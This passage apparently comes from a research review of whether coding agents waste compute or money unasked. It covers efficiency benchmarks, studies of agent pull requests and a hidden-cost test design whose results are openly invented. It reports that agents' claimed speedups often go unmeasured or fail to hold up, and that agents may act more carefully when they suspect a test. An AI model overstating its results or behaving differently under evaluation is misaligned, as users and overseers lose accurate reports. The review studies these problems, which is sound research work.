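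An extra test takes the agent more tokens and time, but using a hash set doesn't, because that code is about as long as code that compares every pair. If the agent knew the lists were large, choosing the slower version would be wasteful. Comparing pairs can still be necessary when the user wants to find near-duplicates, such as two spellings of the same name, because a hash set only finds exact matches.

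### Calling a paid model once per record

A delivered program can also spend money on metered services. Suppose the user wants to sort 100,000 customer messages into categories, and the agent writes a program that sends each message to a language model. Each call contains 500 tokens of instructions and a 100-token message, and the model returns a 10-token label. At the Opus 5.5 prices of $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, each call costs $0.0026, not counting any reasoning tokens.

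| Design | Calls | Cost per run | When it is as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| One call per message | 100,000 | $260 | – |
| 20 messages per call | 5,000 | $70 | The model doesn't mix up the messages |
| Stored answers for repeated messages, if 60% are repeats | 40,000 | $104 | The same text always needs the same label |
| A keyword rule for 90%, the model for the rest | 10,000 | $26 | The rule is as accurate as the model on those 90% |
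| The same rule, then 20 messages per call | 500 | $7 | Both the rule and the larger calls are accurate |

If the program runs every week, the first design costs $13,520 a year and the last costs $364. A cheaper design is not always better, because a crude rule may mislabel messages and putting many messages in one call may lower accuracy. Storing answers for repeated messages carries little risk, so leaving it out is stronger evidence that the agent did not consider cost.

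A judge can count the paid calls a program makes without paying for them, by replacing the paid service with a local stand-in that returns plausible answers and counts the requests. If 600 of 1,000 input messages repeat earlier ones, a program that makes 1,000 requests makes 600 unnecessary ones, which the user would be charged for in real use.

### Whether the prompt asks for speed

A benchmark can show whether an agent writes efficient code unasked only if its prompts don't ask for speed. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026), a review of 628 studies with a large set of new experiments, criticizes two benchmarks, RACE and NoFunEval, on this point. Both name the desired quality in the prompt, so they measure how well a model follows an instruction rather than what it does by default.

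Four other benchmarks measure the speed of short programs.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Measure of speed |
|---|---|---|
| EffiBench | 1,000 problems from LeetCode, a site for programming exercises | Run time and memory use relative to a human-written solution |
| EffiBench-X | Programming contest problems in six languages | Run time relative to a human expert's solution |
| Mercury | Programming problems with many human solutions | Share of tasks solved, weighted by how the run time ranks among human solutions |
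| EvalPerf | 121 tasks with inputs that need a lot of computation | Processor instructions, compared with faster and slower reference solutions |

A benchmark that measures speed may also include a request for efficient code in its prompt. With a phrase such as "write an efficient solution", it would test whether an agent follows instructions rather than what it does by default. Anyone using a score as evidence that agents write efficient code unasked has to check the exact prompt.

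The task itself can also hint that efficiency matters. The problems in EffiBench-X come from contests with strict time and memory limits (Chen, Qi and colleagues, 2025, *Multi-LLM Orchestration for High-Quality Code Generation*). A model that recognises a contest problem may therefore write fast code even if nobody asks for it. A request to add a duplicate check to an office tool contains no such hint.

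### Scores of older and current models

In the best-known result, from EffiBench, GPT-4's programs took on average 3.12 times as long to run as the human-written solutions. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so the figure is not a guide to current agents.

Kadam tested four current models on three of the benchmarks. In the baseline condition, the model receives only the benchmark's task, with no added instruction about quality. This baseline is neutral as long as the task text doesn't ask for speed. Higher scores are better.

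| Model | EvalPerf | EffiBench-X | Mercury |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 78.1 | 47.8 | 75.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 79.4 | 61.3 | 69.7 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 78.1 | 62.2 | 78.6 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 73.4 | 57.1 | 75.5 |

These scores can't be compared directly with the factor of 3.12. Programs that fail their tests get zero, so the scores reflect correctness as well as speed. A score of 47.8 on EffiBench-X doesn't mean the code took about twice as long as an expert's.

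Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest score on EffiBench-X even though it was by far the best of the four at solving new contest problems. In a larger comparison of 13 current models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon, the models that solved more contest problems also wrote cleaner and safer code, with correlations of 0.90 or more in absolute value, but not clearly faster code. The correlation with speed was only 0.22 on EvalPerf and 0.15 on Mercury, and with 13 models, neither is distinguishable from zero. Kadam concludes that stronger models don't write faster code by default.

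EvalPerf is the most reliable of the three measures in the table because it counts processor instructions instead of timing the program. In measurements that Kadam cites, run time varied by 12% between runs of the same program, while instruction counts varied by 0.03%. The choice of measure can change the conclusion. When Kadam tested 22 techniques for making generated code more efficient, all of them produced faster code than a plain prompt on EffiBench, which uses run time, but only 9 improved the instruction-based score.

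### Adding a request to the prompt

To separate what a model does by default from what it can do, researchers can give it the same task with and without a request for efficient code. This differs from telling an agent to limit its own spending, which can change how many steps it takes.

Kadam's closest comparison tested prompts with and without a general instruction that named the quality being measured but made no detailed demand for speed. Each model was called once per task either way. EvalPerf scores were lower with the instruction for all four models, by 0.2 to 5.7 points.

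Giving the instructed models four attempts per task didn't raise any of the 12 scores, for four models on three benchmarks, by more than the margin of error. Three scores fell by more than that, with the largest drop, 9.2 points, for Gemma 4 31B on EvalPerf. A program chose one of the four answers by checking it against the examples in the task and counting warnings from code-checking tools. It didn't measure speed, so the comparison using one attempt per task is the cleaner test of the instruction.

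Other comparisons also found small or inconsistent effects. *TRACE* (2025) tested models that translate code from one programming language to another, comparing a default prompt with three that aimed at performance. One explicitly asked for efficient code, another gave examples of efficient translations, and the third asked the model to revise its answer after seeing how the program ran. Examples helped most consistently, but the gains overall were modest and depended on the model. Revision raised Claude 4's time-efficiency score from 48.8 to 52.3 but lowered the share of correct translations from 93.4% to 91.9%.

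Energy use is a related target, because a program that does less work usually needs less electricity. *Improving the Energy-Efficiency of the Code Generated by LLMs through Effective Prompting* (2026) includes two-turn prompts, in which the model answers the original request and then receives the instruction to "provide a more energy-efficient version". A test of economy can use this design to compare the program the model wrote before anyone mentioned energy with its revision. In one study that Kadam reviewed, energy prompts did not consistently save energy across six models and three types of hardware.

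Asking for speed can even make code slower. In another study in the review, CodeLlama-70B, an older open model, revised its programs after seeing their total run time and memory use. The revised programs took 51.9% longer. When the model saw these figures for each line instead, run time fell by 9.6%. A possible reason for such failures, according to *EffiPair*, is that measurements show how much time and memory a program uses and where, but not how to change it.

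### Reading a large or a small gap

The difference between the two prompts means little unless the judge also has a reference for how fast the code could be. In the duplicate example with 100,000 records, the hash set is that reference.

| Neutral prompt | Prompt asking for speed | Known fast solution | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 seconds | 0.01 seconds | 0.01 seconds | The agent can write fast code but did not do so unasked |
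| 0.01 seconds | 0.01 seconds | 0.01 seconds | The agent writes fast code by default, or the task is too easy to reveal a difference |
| 250 seconds | 250 seconds | 0.01 seconds | The agent did not find the fast version, or the request did not make it look |

A large gap between the two programs is the best evidence that an agent doesn't try to save compute without being asked. It doesn't prove the agent was careless, because the agent may have assumed the list would be short and chosen the version it considered simpler. A judge should also check that both programs are correct, because a program that runs faster but misses duplicates hasn't done the task.

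A small gap between the scores with and without the instruction can have more than one explanation. In Kadam's experiments, both sets of scores left room for improvement, so they resemble the last row more than the middle one. They are weak evidence that the models could have written faster code but didn't.

Chen and colleagues provide evidence that faster code can exist even when a model doesn't find it. They compared two systems that write a program, repair it and then try to make it faster. One used GPT-4o for every stage. The other used up to five models, starting with those that had the best record on similar tasks. The GPT-4o system sped up 33.5% of the correct Rust programs on one benchmark and 16.4% on EffiBench-X, while the system with several models sped up 81.1% and 76.8%. The difference is large, but it isn't an exact measure of what GPT-4o missed because the two systems started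 from different programs.

Across all the languages and benchmarks that Chen and colleagues tested, their system sped up the code for 75% of the solved problems, but the average speed-up was only 1.18 times, or about 15% less time. First answers can therefore often be made faster, but usually by far less than switching from comparing all pairs to using a hash set would achieve.

All of these comparisons used short, self-contained tasks, so they are weak evidence about agents in real repositories. Tasks there don't resemble programming contest problems, and slow code may come from an unnecessary database query or from loading a file repeatedly.

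### When speed is the task

SWE-fficiency and GSO test agents on whole repositories, but their tasks explicitly request faster code, so they measure agents' ability to optimize code rather than their tendency to write efficient code unprompted. The results are still useful as an upper bound, because an agent that can't speed up slow code on request is unlikely to avoid writing it in the first place.

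Ma, Hashemi and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-FFICIENCY*, took 498 tasks from nine Python projects, including the data libraries NumPy and pandas. In each task, a developer had once made the project faster without changing what it does. The agent receives the older code and a slow example program, and has to make that program run faster without breaking the project's own tests. Its score on each task is:

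Speed-up ratio = agent's speed-up ÷ developer's speed-up

If the developer made the program five times as fast and the agent made it 1.2 times as fast, the ratio is 1.2/5 = 0.24. Leaving the code unchanged or submitting a patch that breaks a test would score 1/5 = 0.2, so a ratio of 0.24 means the agent achieved almost nothing on that task.

The overall score is the harmonic mean of the ratios, which weights low values heavily. Ratios of 1.0 and 0.1, for example, average 0.18 rather than 0.55. Among the 15 models that Ma and colleagues tested in the OpenHands harness, Claude 4.5 Opus scored highest at 0.225, followed by GPT-5 at 0.157 and GPT-5.2 at 0.148. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored lowest at 0.024. Every model was far behind the developers, although a score of 0.225 doesn't mean that the best agent achieved 22.5% of a typical developer's improvement.

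Ma and colleagues also report that the agents often missed the part of the code that the developer had improved, and favoured small changes suited to the example program over changes to the underlying structure. Many of the agents' patches broke existing tests.

GSO contains 102 optimisation tasks. A script checks that the agent's code still gives the right results, and hidden performance tests measure its speed. In the first results, from 2025, agents solved fewer than 5% of the tasks.

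Those results concern models from 2025 or earlier. When Kadam ran the 13 current models on both benchmarks, their scores correlated strongly with their success on DeepSWE, a set of long repository tasks (0.95 for GSO and 0.98 for SWE-fficiency). Stronger models are better at speeding up code when speed is the task, but they showed no clear advantage on short tasks whose prompts didn't ask for efficient code. This suggests that models able to write faster code may not do so by default. However, the tasks also differ in length and type, which could explain some of the contrast, and three weak models near the bottom of every repository benchmark make the correlations look stronger.

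SWE-fficiency and GSO are both sensitive to hardware. Kadam cites a study that reran the developers' own patches on four types of machine. The patches met the benchmark's rules for a valid speed-up every time in 411 of the 498 SWE-fficiency tasks, but in only 39 of the 102 GSO tasks. Small differences between agents on GSO may therefore depend on the machine.

### Performance changes in real repositories

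Coding agents also submit performance improvements to public projects as pull requests, which are proposed changes that maintainers can accept or reject. These changes are explicitly meant to improve speed, so they aren't evidence that agents save compute or money without being asked either. They do show whether agents measure the savings they claim.

Peng, Calvo and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Coding Agents Optimize Software and Report Performance Validation?*, compared 1,130 performance pull requests by agents with 1,130 by people.

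| Measure | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted by maintainers | 54.4% | 73.3% |
| Gives some evidence for the change | 82.3% | 80.6% |
| Relies on benchmarks | 46.1% | 57.2% |
| Reports a performance figure, among requests with evidence | 50.9% | 52.4% |

About 42% of all requests in each group reported a performance figure (the second row multiplied by the fourth). The others offered no evidence or relied on something else, such as an argument that the new algorithm should be faster. The gap in the use of benchmarks had closed by the end of the study period in June 2026. Both agents and human developers therefore leave many speed-ups unmeasured.

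Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Merged, Not Measured* that only 11% of 1,262 performance fixes by six agents included a performance test or benchmark. This figure is lower than that of Peng, Calvo and colleagues partly because it counts only tests added to the project, while theirs also counts numbers reported in the description. Those numbers can support the original claim, but the user needs a lasting test to catch later slowdowns.

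Maintainers can accept a large claimed speedup with little checking. In the scheduling program Cal.com, the agent Devin changed a function that took about 6 seconds to process hundreds of date ranges. It replaced a nested loop, similar to the all-pairs comparison, with a faster lookup and reported that the function now took about 70 milliseconds. It also added a test that would fail if the function took more than 2 seconds. A maintainer suggested lowering the limit to 1 second, but even then the test would pass if the function ran 14 times slower than Devin reported. The maintainers accepted the change after about an hour, and nobody reported repeating the measurement.

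Qi and colleagues then ran some of the fixes themselves. Of 30 accepted fixes, 18 delivered the claimed improvement, 3 delivered less, and 9 brought no significant gain or made the code slower. They chose fixes that also changed a test, so the 60% success rate may not apply to all accepted fixes. They also ran 23 rejected fixes that had reported a measurement, and confirmed only 6 of those claims. That part was a small pilot with three runs per fix, mostly on example programs that agents had built.

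Repeated computation and redundant data processing caused 44% of the problems that the agents fixed. A judge can look for both in newly delivered code, for instance by counting how often a program reads the same file or sends the same database query.

### When simple, slow code is the right choice

For small inputs, slow code is often good enough. Comparing all pairs among 1,000 records takes 25 milliseconds, which nobody would notice in a report that runs once a day. If the faster version is longer or harder to understand, the user may spend more on maintaining it than they save on computing.

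Optimising code can also introduce errors. Of the 30 accepted fixes that Qi and colleagues ran, 14 changed the program's behaviour on inputs that the tests did not cover. Xue, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in the benchmark *SWE-NFI*, asked agents to make 188 improvements to existing Python code without changing what the code does. The improvements covered documentation, error handling, use of libraries, coding style and program logic rather than run time, but the results point to the same risk. Even with the best agent, only 70.0% of the valid outputs passed all the checks for unchanged behaviour. An agent that rewrites working code for speed without being asked may therefore cost its user more than it saves.

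These risks are greatest when an agent changes code that already works. They are a weaker reason to write slow code in the first place, especially if the fast version is just as short. For 1,000 records, using a hash set does no harm, but adding a database, a cache and parallel processing would be excessive.

It therefore matters whether the agent knew the input size, and a test can provide this information without mentioning cost. The repository could contain a sample file with 100,000 rows, or a log showing how many records last night's job processed. The trajectory then shows whether the agent opened the file or log. If it did and still compared all pairs, it had the information it needed to avoid the waste.

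Running the same task with a small file helps show whether the agent takes file size into account. An agent that writes slow code only for the small file has probably considered the size. If it writes the all-pairs version for both files, its choice doesn't depend on size. If it uses a hash set for both, it may habitually write efficient code, or it may know the usual solution to this problem.

To find out how the delivered code behaves as the input grows, the judge can time it on n records and again on 2n, written T(n) and T(2n):

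Growth exponent = log₂(T(2n) ÷ T(n))

The all-pairs version takes 62.5 seconds for 50,000 records and 250 seconds for 100,000. Doubling the records quadruples the time, so the exponent is 2, and ten times as many records will take about 100 times as long. The hash-set version takes twice as long for twice the records, so its exponent is 1.

Test inputs have to be large enough for differences in speed to show. Kadam cites a study that reran 1,538 tasks from EffiBench, Mercury, EvalPerf and another benchmark 30 times each. On the benchmarks' own tests, only 6.11% of the solutions labelled as fast were significantly faster than the standard ones. A judge who relied on those tests would often find no difference between efficient and inefficient code.

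## Building a test in which cost is never mentioned

An agent can learn from a sample file with 100,000 rows that its input is large, even if nobody has mentioned speed. A tester can examine spending the same way, by leaving a true price where the agent can find it and recording what the agent spends. This is a hidden-cost test if nobody tells the agent that its spending affects its score. Most published tests of spending instead state prices or a budget at the start.

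### What tests with stated prices measure

*CostBench* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2025) gave ten models travel-planning tasks in which every tool has a price. A basic tool does one step and costs between 15 and 25 units. A composite tool does several steps and costs a little more or a little less than the basic tools it replaces. The agent sees the price list and has to reach the goal as cheaply as it can.

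| Model | Completed the task, 5 steps | Took the cheapest path, 5 steps | Took the cheapest path, 8 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92.1% | 95.5% | 74.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.5% | 83.7% | 35.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 90.6% | 33.6% | 6.3% |
| GPT-4o | 90.3% | 13.7% | – |

Most models completed the task far more often than they completed it at the lowest cost. In the hardest setting, when prices changed partway through the task, even GPT-5 took the cheapest path in only 34.9% of cases.

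These models date from 2025 or earlier, but the results still help with designing a hidden-cost test. Leaving out runs with repeated or extra calls cut GPT-4o's average overspending by 81%, so a tester has to record every call, not just the agent's route. Models also found the cheapest path more often when prices differed more, so the two routes in a hidden-cost test should have very different prices. Otherwise, an agent might pick the expensive one because of an arithmetic error.

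*EcoAgent-Bench* (Wu, Gong et al., 2026) adds tasks in which the expensive choice is the right one. Its 304 tasks come with a budget and a price list, on which a keyword search costs 18 units and a deep-research tool costs 260. Some tasks can be solved with a cheap search, while others require deep research. Of the three models that used these priced tools, GPT-5.4 spent the least, an average of 97 units per task, but it solved only 3.9% of the tasks within budget. Claude Sonnet spent 207 units per task and solved 24.0%, which works out to about 860 units per solved task, compared with about 2,490 for GPT-5.4. In the main experiment, GPT-5.4 never used deep research on 115 tasks that required it. When the budget was twice the cost of the research path, it used deep research on only three of them.

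Both benchmarks measure how well an agent plans when it knows the cost, so a high score doesn't show that the agent would economise if nobody mentioned cost. A low score may reflect poor planning rather than indifference to cost.

### Cheap choices without an instruction

Gebreegziabher, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Behavioral Fabric of LLM-Powered GUI Agents*, came closer to a hidden-cost test. They built copies of shopping, travel and housing websites and had four web agents complete 14 tasks on them. In the baseline condition, the agents received only the task, such as buying milk, with no mention of thrift or any other value. The prices were visible on the page.

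The agents tended to buy cheaper products. On average, the headphones they bought were at the 9th percentile of the available prices, the milk at the 28th and the shoes at the 42nd. The shoes they bought cost $44.26 on average, compared with $50.09 for all suitable pairs.

This is weak evidence of thrift. The baseline has 55 usable runs across 14 tasks and four agents, or about one per combination, so the shopping result probably rests on about a dozen purchases. Agents also tended to take the first option on the screen, which would look like thrift if cheap products were near the top. Even agents explicitly told to be frugal consistently chose the first headphones with a discount badge when comparable ones without a badge cost less. They may have been responding to signs of a bargain rather than comparing prices. The study also covers what agents buy for a user, not what they spend while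 working.

A search of research preprints found no coding benchmark that scores an agent's spending without telling the agent. The search did not cover the wider web, and AI companies may run such tests privately. *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* (Nabi, Ul Alam and colleagues, 2026) likewise reports that no earlier evaluation of agent costs randomises whether the agent knows its budget.

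Some coding benchmarks calculate costs after the runs. *SWE-Clar* (2026), which tests agents on incomplete client requirements, reports that GPT-6 Astra cost $5.39 per task and Claude Fable 5.1 cost $11.03, although Astra met slightly more of the requirements. In *Benchmarking LLM Agents for Behaviorally Adequate Test Generation from Software Requirements* (2026), the average cost of a run ranged from $0.04 to $1.16, and the more expensive set-ups were not reliably better. These figures don't show how much of the spending was wasted, because neither paper established what the cheapest adequate run would have cost.

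*Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) uses 205 scenarios to test whether agents discover and meet unstated requirements other than cost. For example, an agent asked to delete old documents to free up space should check that backups exist. The best of 16 models met all the requirements in 48.3% of the scenarios. The results overstate how often agents would fail in ordinary use, because Sirdeshmukh and Wetter kept only scenarios that at least one leading model had failed. Choosing the tasks before seeing any results would avoid this bias in a test of how often agents overspend.

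### Setting up the task and the ledger

The task needs a cheap route and an expensive route to the same result. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026), a paper on computer permissions, counts a choice as excessive if the agent uses a tool with more access than necessary before trying a sufficient one with less. Applied to price, this means an agent overspends if it pays for a route before ruling out a cheaper one that would have been enough. The paper also covers agents that switch to a more powerful tool after a temporary failure. A tester can recreate this by making the free route fail once with a network timeout, then checking whether the agent retries it before paying.

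The tester records the spending in a ledger outside the agent's machine. A small program can replace the paid command, add the price to the ledger and run the real tests on the tester's hardware. The agent gets genuine results, and the tester doesn't pay the listed price. The ledger must include paid calls from every program the agent starts, because the agent's own log can miss some, as it did in the Codex case.

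The price should appear where a careful engineer would look, such as the project's testing guide, and it should match the amount charged in the ledger. It should be stated as a fact, such as "Billed at $4.00 per run", without instructions such as "expensive, use sparingly".

Next, the tester needs a reference path, the cheapest known way of completing the task to the same standard. In CostBench, a program can calculate it from the fixed list of tools. A coding task has no such list, so the tester can have an engineer solve the task, run several agents with instructions to keep costs low, and take the cheapest successful attempt. The score for spending is then:

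Excess spend = cost of a successful run − cost of the reference path

If an agent later succeeds at a lower cost than the reference path, the tester has to lower the reference cost and rescore all the runs. The tester also needs to score success separately, using tests the agent can't see.

### A worked example with five conditions

The following design is illustrative, and its results are invented. An image library produces the wrong size for photos with an odd width, and the user asks the agent to fix this. The project has two test commands. The quick one covers resizing, takes 20 seconds on the local machine and costs nothing. The full one runs the same tests and also checks code for graphics processors (GPUs). It takes 15 minutes on a machine rented at $16 an hour, so each run costs $4.

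The GPU code never calls the resizing function, as the agent can see in the source files, so running the full suite after the quick tests pass would reveal nothing more about the patch. On the reference path, the agent reads the function, corrects it and runs the quick tests, which costs $0.30 in tokens and incurs no GPU charge.

The agent has to print a list of the test commands to find their names, so the tester can use that list to show the price to every agent that runs tests.

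| Condition | Sentence added to the user's request | Where the price appears |
|---|---|---|
| Price not discoverable | A neutral one | Nowhere |
| Price in a file | The same neutral one | The project's testing guide |
| Price in tool output | The same neutral one | The list of test commands |
| Low cost requested | "Please keep costs low." | The list of test commands |
| Cost declared unimportant | "Cost does not matter." | The list of test commands |

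In the first three rows, the request stays the same and only the surroundings change. Lia and Roy Dipta (2026) used this approach in *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*. Their benchmark, BackDrop, adds hazards to 618 everyday tasks in simulated apps, such as a message from another person that contradicts the user. With all the hazards present, the average success rate of 16 models fell from 69.5% to 31.3%. Because the instruction and the correct result had not changed, they could attribute the fall to the surroundings. The "cost" in their title is lost success rather than money, but a tester who changes only whether a price is visible can likewise attribute a change in spending to that price.

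The neutral sentence is necessary because any added text can change how an agent works. In Nabi and colleagues' experiment, adding an unrelated sentence raised the share of solved program-repair runs by 7.2 percentage points. That sentence mentioned automated evaluations, which may itself have had an effect. "This project uses Python 3.12" would be safer. The testing guide and the list of commands also need a neutral line wherever the price is left out.

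Suppose the tester runs the agent 50 times in each condition, and it solves the task in 40 runs per condition. Tokens cost an average of $0.50 per solved run.

| Condition | Full-suite runs per solved run | Cost per solved run | Excess spend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price not discoverable | 1.5 | $6.50 | $6.20 |
| Price in a file | 1.2 | $5.30 | $5.00 |
| Price in tool output | 0.6 | $2.90 | $2.60 |
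| Low cost requested | 0.1 | $0.90 | $0.60 |
| Cost declared unimportant | 1.6 | $6.90 | $6.60 |

For example, the excess spend in the first row is 1.5 × $4 + $0.50 − $0.30 = $6.20.

### What the differences isolate

| Conditions compared | Difference | What it isolates |
|---|---|---|
| Price not discoverable and price in tool output | $3.60 | The effect of seeing the price, without a request to save |
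| Price in a file and price in tool output | $2.40 | The expense of not looking for the price |
| Price in tool output and low cost requested | $2.00 | Savings the agent can make but doesn't make unasked |
| Cost declared unimportant and price in tool output | $4.00 | Whether the agent treats silence as permission to spend |

This invented agent spends much less when it sees the price, even though nobody has asked it to save. It saves $2.00 more when the user asks it to. Telling it that cost is unimportant raises its spending by $4.00, so it doesn't assume it can spend freely when the user says nothing about cost.

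The price in the file may have had a small effect because the agent rarely saw it, so a tester should record how often it did, as Lia and Roy Dipta do for planted text. Suppose the agent opened the testing guide in 12 of the 40 solved runs. It used the full suite 0.5 times per run in those 12 and 1.5 times in the other 28, which gives the average of 1.2. The agent apparently responds to the price but seldom looks for it. However, the agent may also have been more careful in other ways in those 12 runs. The tool-output condition gives better evidence of how the agent responds to the price, because every agent that tests sees it.

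If spending were about the same whether or not a price was visible, and fell only when the user asked for low cost, that would mean the agent can save but does not unless asked. If spending were low in all five conditions, that would mean the agent habitually uses the quick tests, possibly to save time rather than money. If spending stayed high even when the user asked for low cost, the agent might not have understood that the quick tests were enough.

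In the condition without a price, the agent had no way to learn how much it was spending, so its spending does not show that it ignores money. But it could see that one command takes 20 seconds and the other 15 minutes, so needless full runs in this condition still waste time and compute.

### How many runs the test needs

Let V₁ and V₂ be the variances in two conditions and d the difference the tester wants to detect. For an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level, the number of solved runs needed in each condition is about:

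n = 7.85 × (V₁ + V₂) ÷ d²

The number of full-suite runs is a count, so the simplest assumption is that its variance equals its average. Comparing no discoverable price with a price in tool output then requires 7.85 × (1.5 + 0.6) ÷ 0.9² = 21 solved runs per condition. The other three comparisons in the table require between 18 and 40, so 40 solved runs per condition are enough for all four. Comparing no discoverable price with a price in a file would require 236, because the difference is only 0.3 full-suite runs.

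Real agents probably vary more than this. In the Django run that Hu and colleagues describe, the agent ran the same test eight times without changing its patch. In the test proposed here, a single run that executes the full suite ten times would add $40. If the variance is three times the average, the tester needs three times as many runs. A pilot of about 20 runs gives a first estimate of the variance.

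Differences in token costs are harder to detect. By the earlier estimate, it takes about 200 runs per condition to find a 10% difference, which is only five cents on this task. A test that never mentions cost is much cheaper to run if one clearly defined action carries a large charge.

Fifty runs of the same task would show only how an agent handles that task. It is better to write ten tasks of the same kind and run each five times in every condition. With five conditions, that makes 250 runs, or about $125 in tokens at $0.50 per run. Each task has to appear in every condition because costs differ between tasks, by a factor of up to 492 in the data of *Trajectory-Aware Benchmark Subset Selection for Cost-Efficient Software Engineering Agent Regression Testing* (2026). Runs of the same task also resemble each other, so the margin of error has to account for the number of tasks as well as the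 number of runs. Nabi and colleagues did this with 136 tasks and four runs of each per condition, and their main comparison had a margin of about 3.5 percentage points.

### A price nobody could know

If the price appears only in an obscure file, the test penalises the agent for missing something that a good engineer would also miss. Lia and Roy Dipta require every planted text in BackDrop to have four properties, which also apply to prices with small changes. The agent must be able to reach the price with its tools, and it must have a reason to look there. Paying must be a mistake rather than an acceptable choice, and the agent must have the information it needs to choose the cheaper option.

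People should check these properties before testing any agent. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter had two independent experts confirm that each requirement was discoverable and that users would generally expect it. For a coding task, the tester can give the repository to a few engineers and see how many find the price. If most don't, the file condition is unfair and the price should be somewhere easier to find.

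### An expensive route that is really better

Running the full suite counts as waste only if it adds nothing. To check this kind of assumption, Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call*, ran models without a tool, with compulsory use of it and with a free choice. On one set of questions, GPT-5.5 scored 0.85 without web search, 0.86 with compulsory search and 0.85 when it could choose. Searching only where it turned out to help would have raised the score to 0.94, so search helped on some questions and did harm on others, and these effects nearly cancelled out in the averages.

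A tester can run the repair task in the same three ways: with only the quick tests, with a compulsory full suite, and with both available. If the agent succeeded much more often with the compulsory full suite than with only the quick tests, that would show the full suite is useful. Finding no gap would be much weaker evidence that it isn't, because at a success rate of 80%, reliably detecting a difference of three percentage points takes about 2,800 runs per condition. A benefit of that size would justify the $4 whenever a missed bug costs the user more than about $133.

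The better safeguard is to choose a bug where the structure of the code rules out any benefit from the expensive step. In the example, the GPU tests never call the function the agent changes, so they can't detect a mistake in it.

### Hints the tester did not intend

The agent may read about cost somewhere else, as in the forecasting prompt of Bai and colleagues, or the harness may discourage repeated work, as Claude Code does. If the harness includes instructions to limit spending, low spending in the neutral conditions is partly a response to them. The tester should save the complete prompt that reaches the model and search it for words such as "cost", "expensive", "budget" and "efficient". If those passages can be removed, running the test with and without them shows how much they affect spending.

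An agent may also suspect that it is being tested and behave more carefully than usual. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that models very rarely voiced this suspicion, but treats the rate as a lower bound because a model can suspect a test without writing it down. The rate also depends on the model and the setting. In *Trilemma* (2026), a simulation with personal assistants, two DeepSeek models voiced suspicion in 68% to 74% of cases, and every other model in at most 20%.

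Coding agents write about tests all the time, so it is difficult to search the logs for signs that an agent suspects it is being evaluated. *Instrumental Choices* (2026) describes a search of 1,680 runs with a strict and a broad list of terms. Most of the matches were ordinary language about the task, so a person has to read them in context. Asking the agent directly doesn't work well either. In *I must delete the evidence* (2026), some models treated the question itself as a sign of an evaluation.

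A test is more useful if the task looks like ordinary work, with a real project's history and no mention of evaluations, and if the report shows how often each model said it suspected a test in each condition. If an agent spends much less in the runs where it voices suspicion, the overall average probably makes it look thriftier than it is in normal use.

### Scores that reward doing nothing

An agent that does no work spends the least. Lia and Roy Dipta checked that such an agent would fail all 3,678 versions of their tasks. In a hidden-cost test, the tester can run the hidden tests on the unchanged code, which should fail them. Excess spend counts only successful runs, so an idle agent gets no spending score.

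An agent that gives up on difficult tasks has a low average excess spend because only its easy successes count. The tester should therefore publish the success rate next to the excess spend, along with the cost-of-pass, which includes the cost of failed runs.

An agent that always avoids long tests would also do well on the resizing task, even if it ignores price. To detect such an agent, the tester can add a second task where the bug is in GPU code that the quick tests don't cover, so only the full suite can confirm a fix. The reference path for that task costs $4.30. The table shows invented results for three simple policies and ignores small differences in token costs.

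| Policy | Solves the resizing bug | Solves the GPU bug | Excess spend, resizing | Excess spend, GPU bug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never run the full suite | 80% | 20% | $0 | −$4 |
| Always run it once | 80% | 80% | $4 | $0 |
| Run it only when it can help | 80% | 80% | $0 | $0 |

The −$4 comes from lucky fixes that the agent never confirmed, and the tester shouldn't lower the reference path's cost because of them. A run that skips the full test suite doesn't meet the same standard, even if its patch is correct.

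EcoAgent-Bench combines opposite tasks of this kind by taking the lower of two success rates, one for tasks that often call for an expensive choice and one for tasks that call for saving. A scripted policy that always paid for deep research solved 76.3% of all the tasks but scored only 12.2% on this measure, because exceeding the budget counts as failure. In a hidden-cost test, the agent has no budget to exceed, so the policy that never pays scores 20% and the other two both score 80%. One of those two wastes $4 on the resizing task, which is visible only if the test also measures excess spend there.

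## What changes when cost is mentioned

The five-condition comparison changes a single sentence to find savings that an agent can make but doesn't unless asked. Published experiments usually change more, adding a page of advice, a limit or a fuller description of the task. Each of these can lower the bill without making the agent more careful about cost.

### Seven principles written by developers

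Hu and colleagues then tried to remove the waste they had found in their log study by writing seven general principles and adding them to each agent's standing instructions. They tested the same four agents on 300 new tasks, 200 from SWE-bench Verified and 100 from SWE-bench Pro. The table compares each agent with and without the principles.

| Agent and model | Verified: cost | Verified: solved | Pro: cost | Pro: solved |
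|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | −13.94% | −1.5 points | −1.51% | −2.3 points |
| Mini-SWE-Agent, Sonnet 4.6 | −41.73% | +0.5 points | −33.00% | 0.0 points |
| Mini-SWE-Agent, MiniMax-M3 | −16.03% | −2.2 points | −7.88% | +2.0 points |
| Mini-SWE-Agent, Qwen-3.5 Plus | −11.34% | No clear fall | +3.57% | +1.0 point |

Mentioning cost had the clearest effect on Sonnet 4.6 in Mini-SWE-Agent. Its cost per task on SWE-bench Verified fell from about $0.64 to $0.37, and it solved slightly more tasks.

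The principles failed to save money in two of the eight settings, both on SWE-bench Pro. Qwen's cost rose a little, and Claude Code's fell, but only within the normal variation between runs. Claude Code also solved fewer Pro tasks, so its cost per solved task rose by 3.58%.

With the principles, Claude Code spent about $0.08 less per task on SWE-bench Verified, but its success rate fell by 1.5 percentage points, a drop that Hu and colleagues consider larger than normal variation. If a solved task is worth more than about $5, that loss outweighs the saving. Hu and colleagues ran most of these set-ups only once, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

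### Whether the principles teach or restrain

The principles describe a way of working and contain no mention of prices and no instruction to save money. The closest they come is a remark that submitting a correct but unverified patch is better than running out of budget.

| Principle | What the agent should do | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
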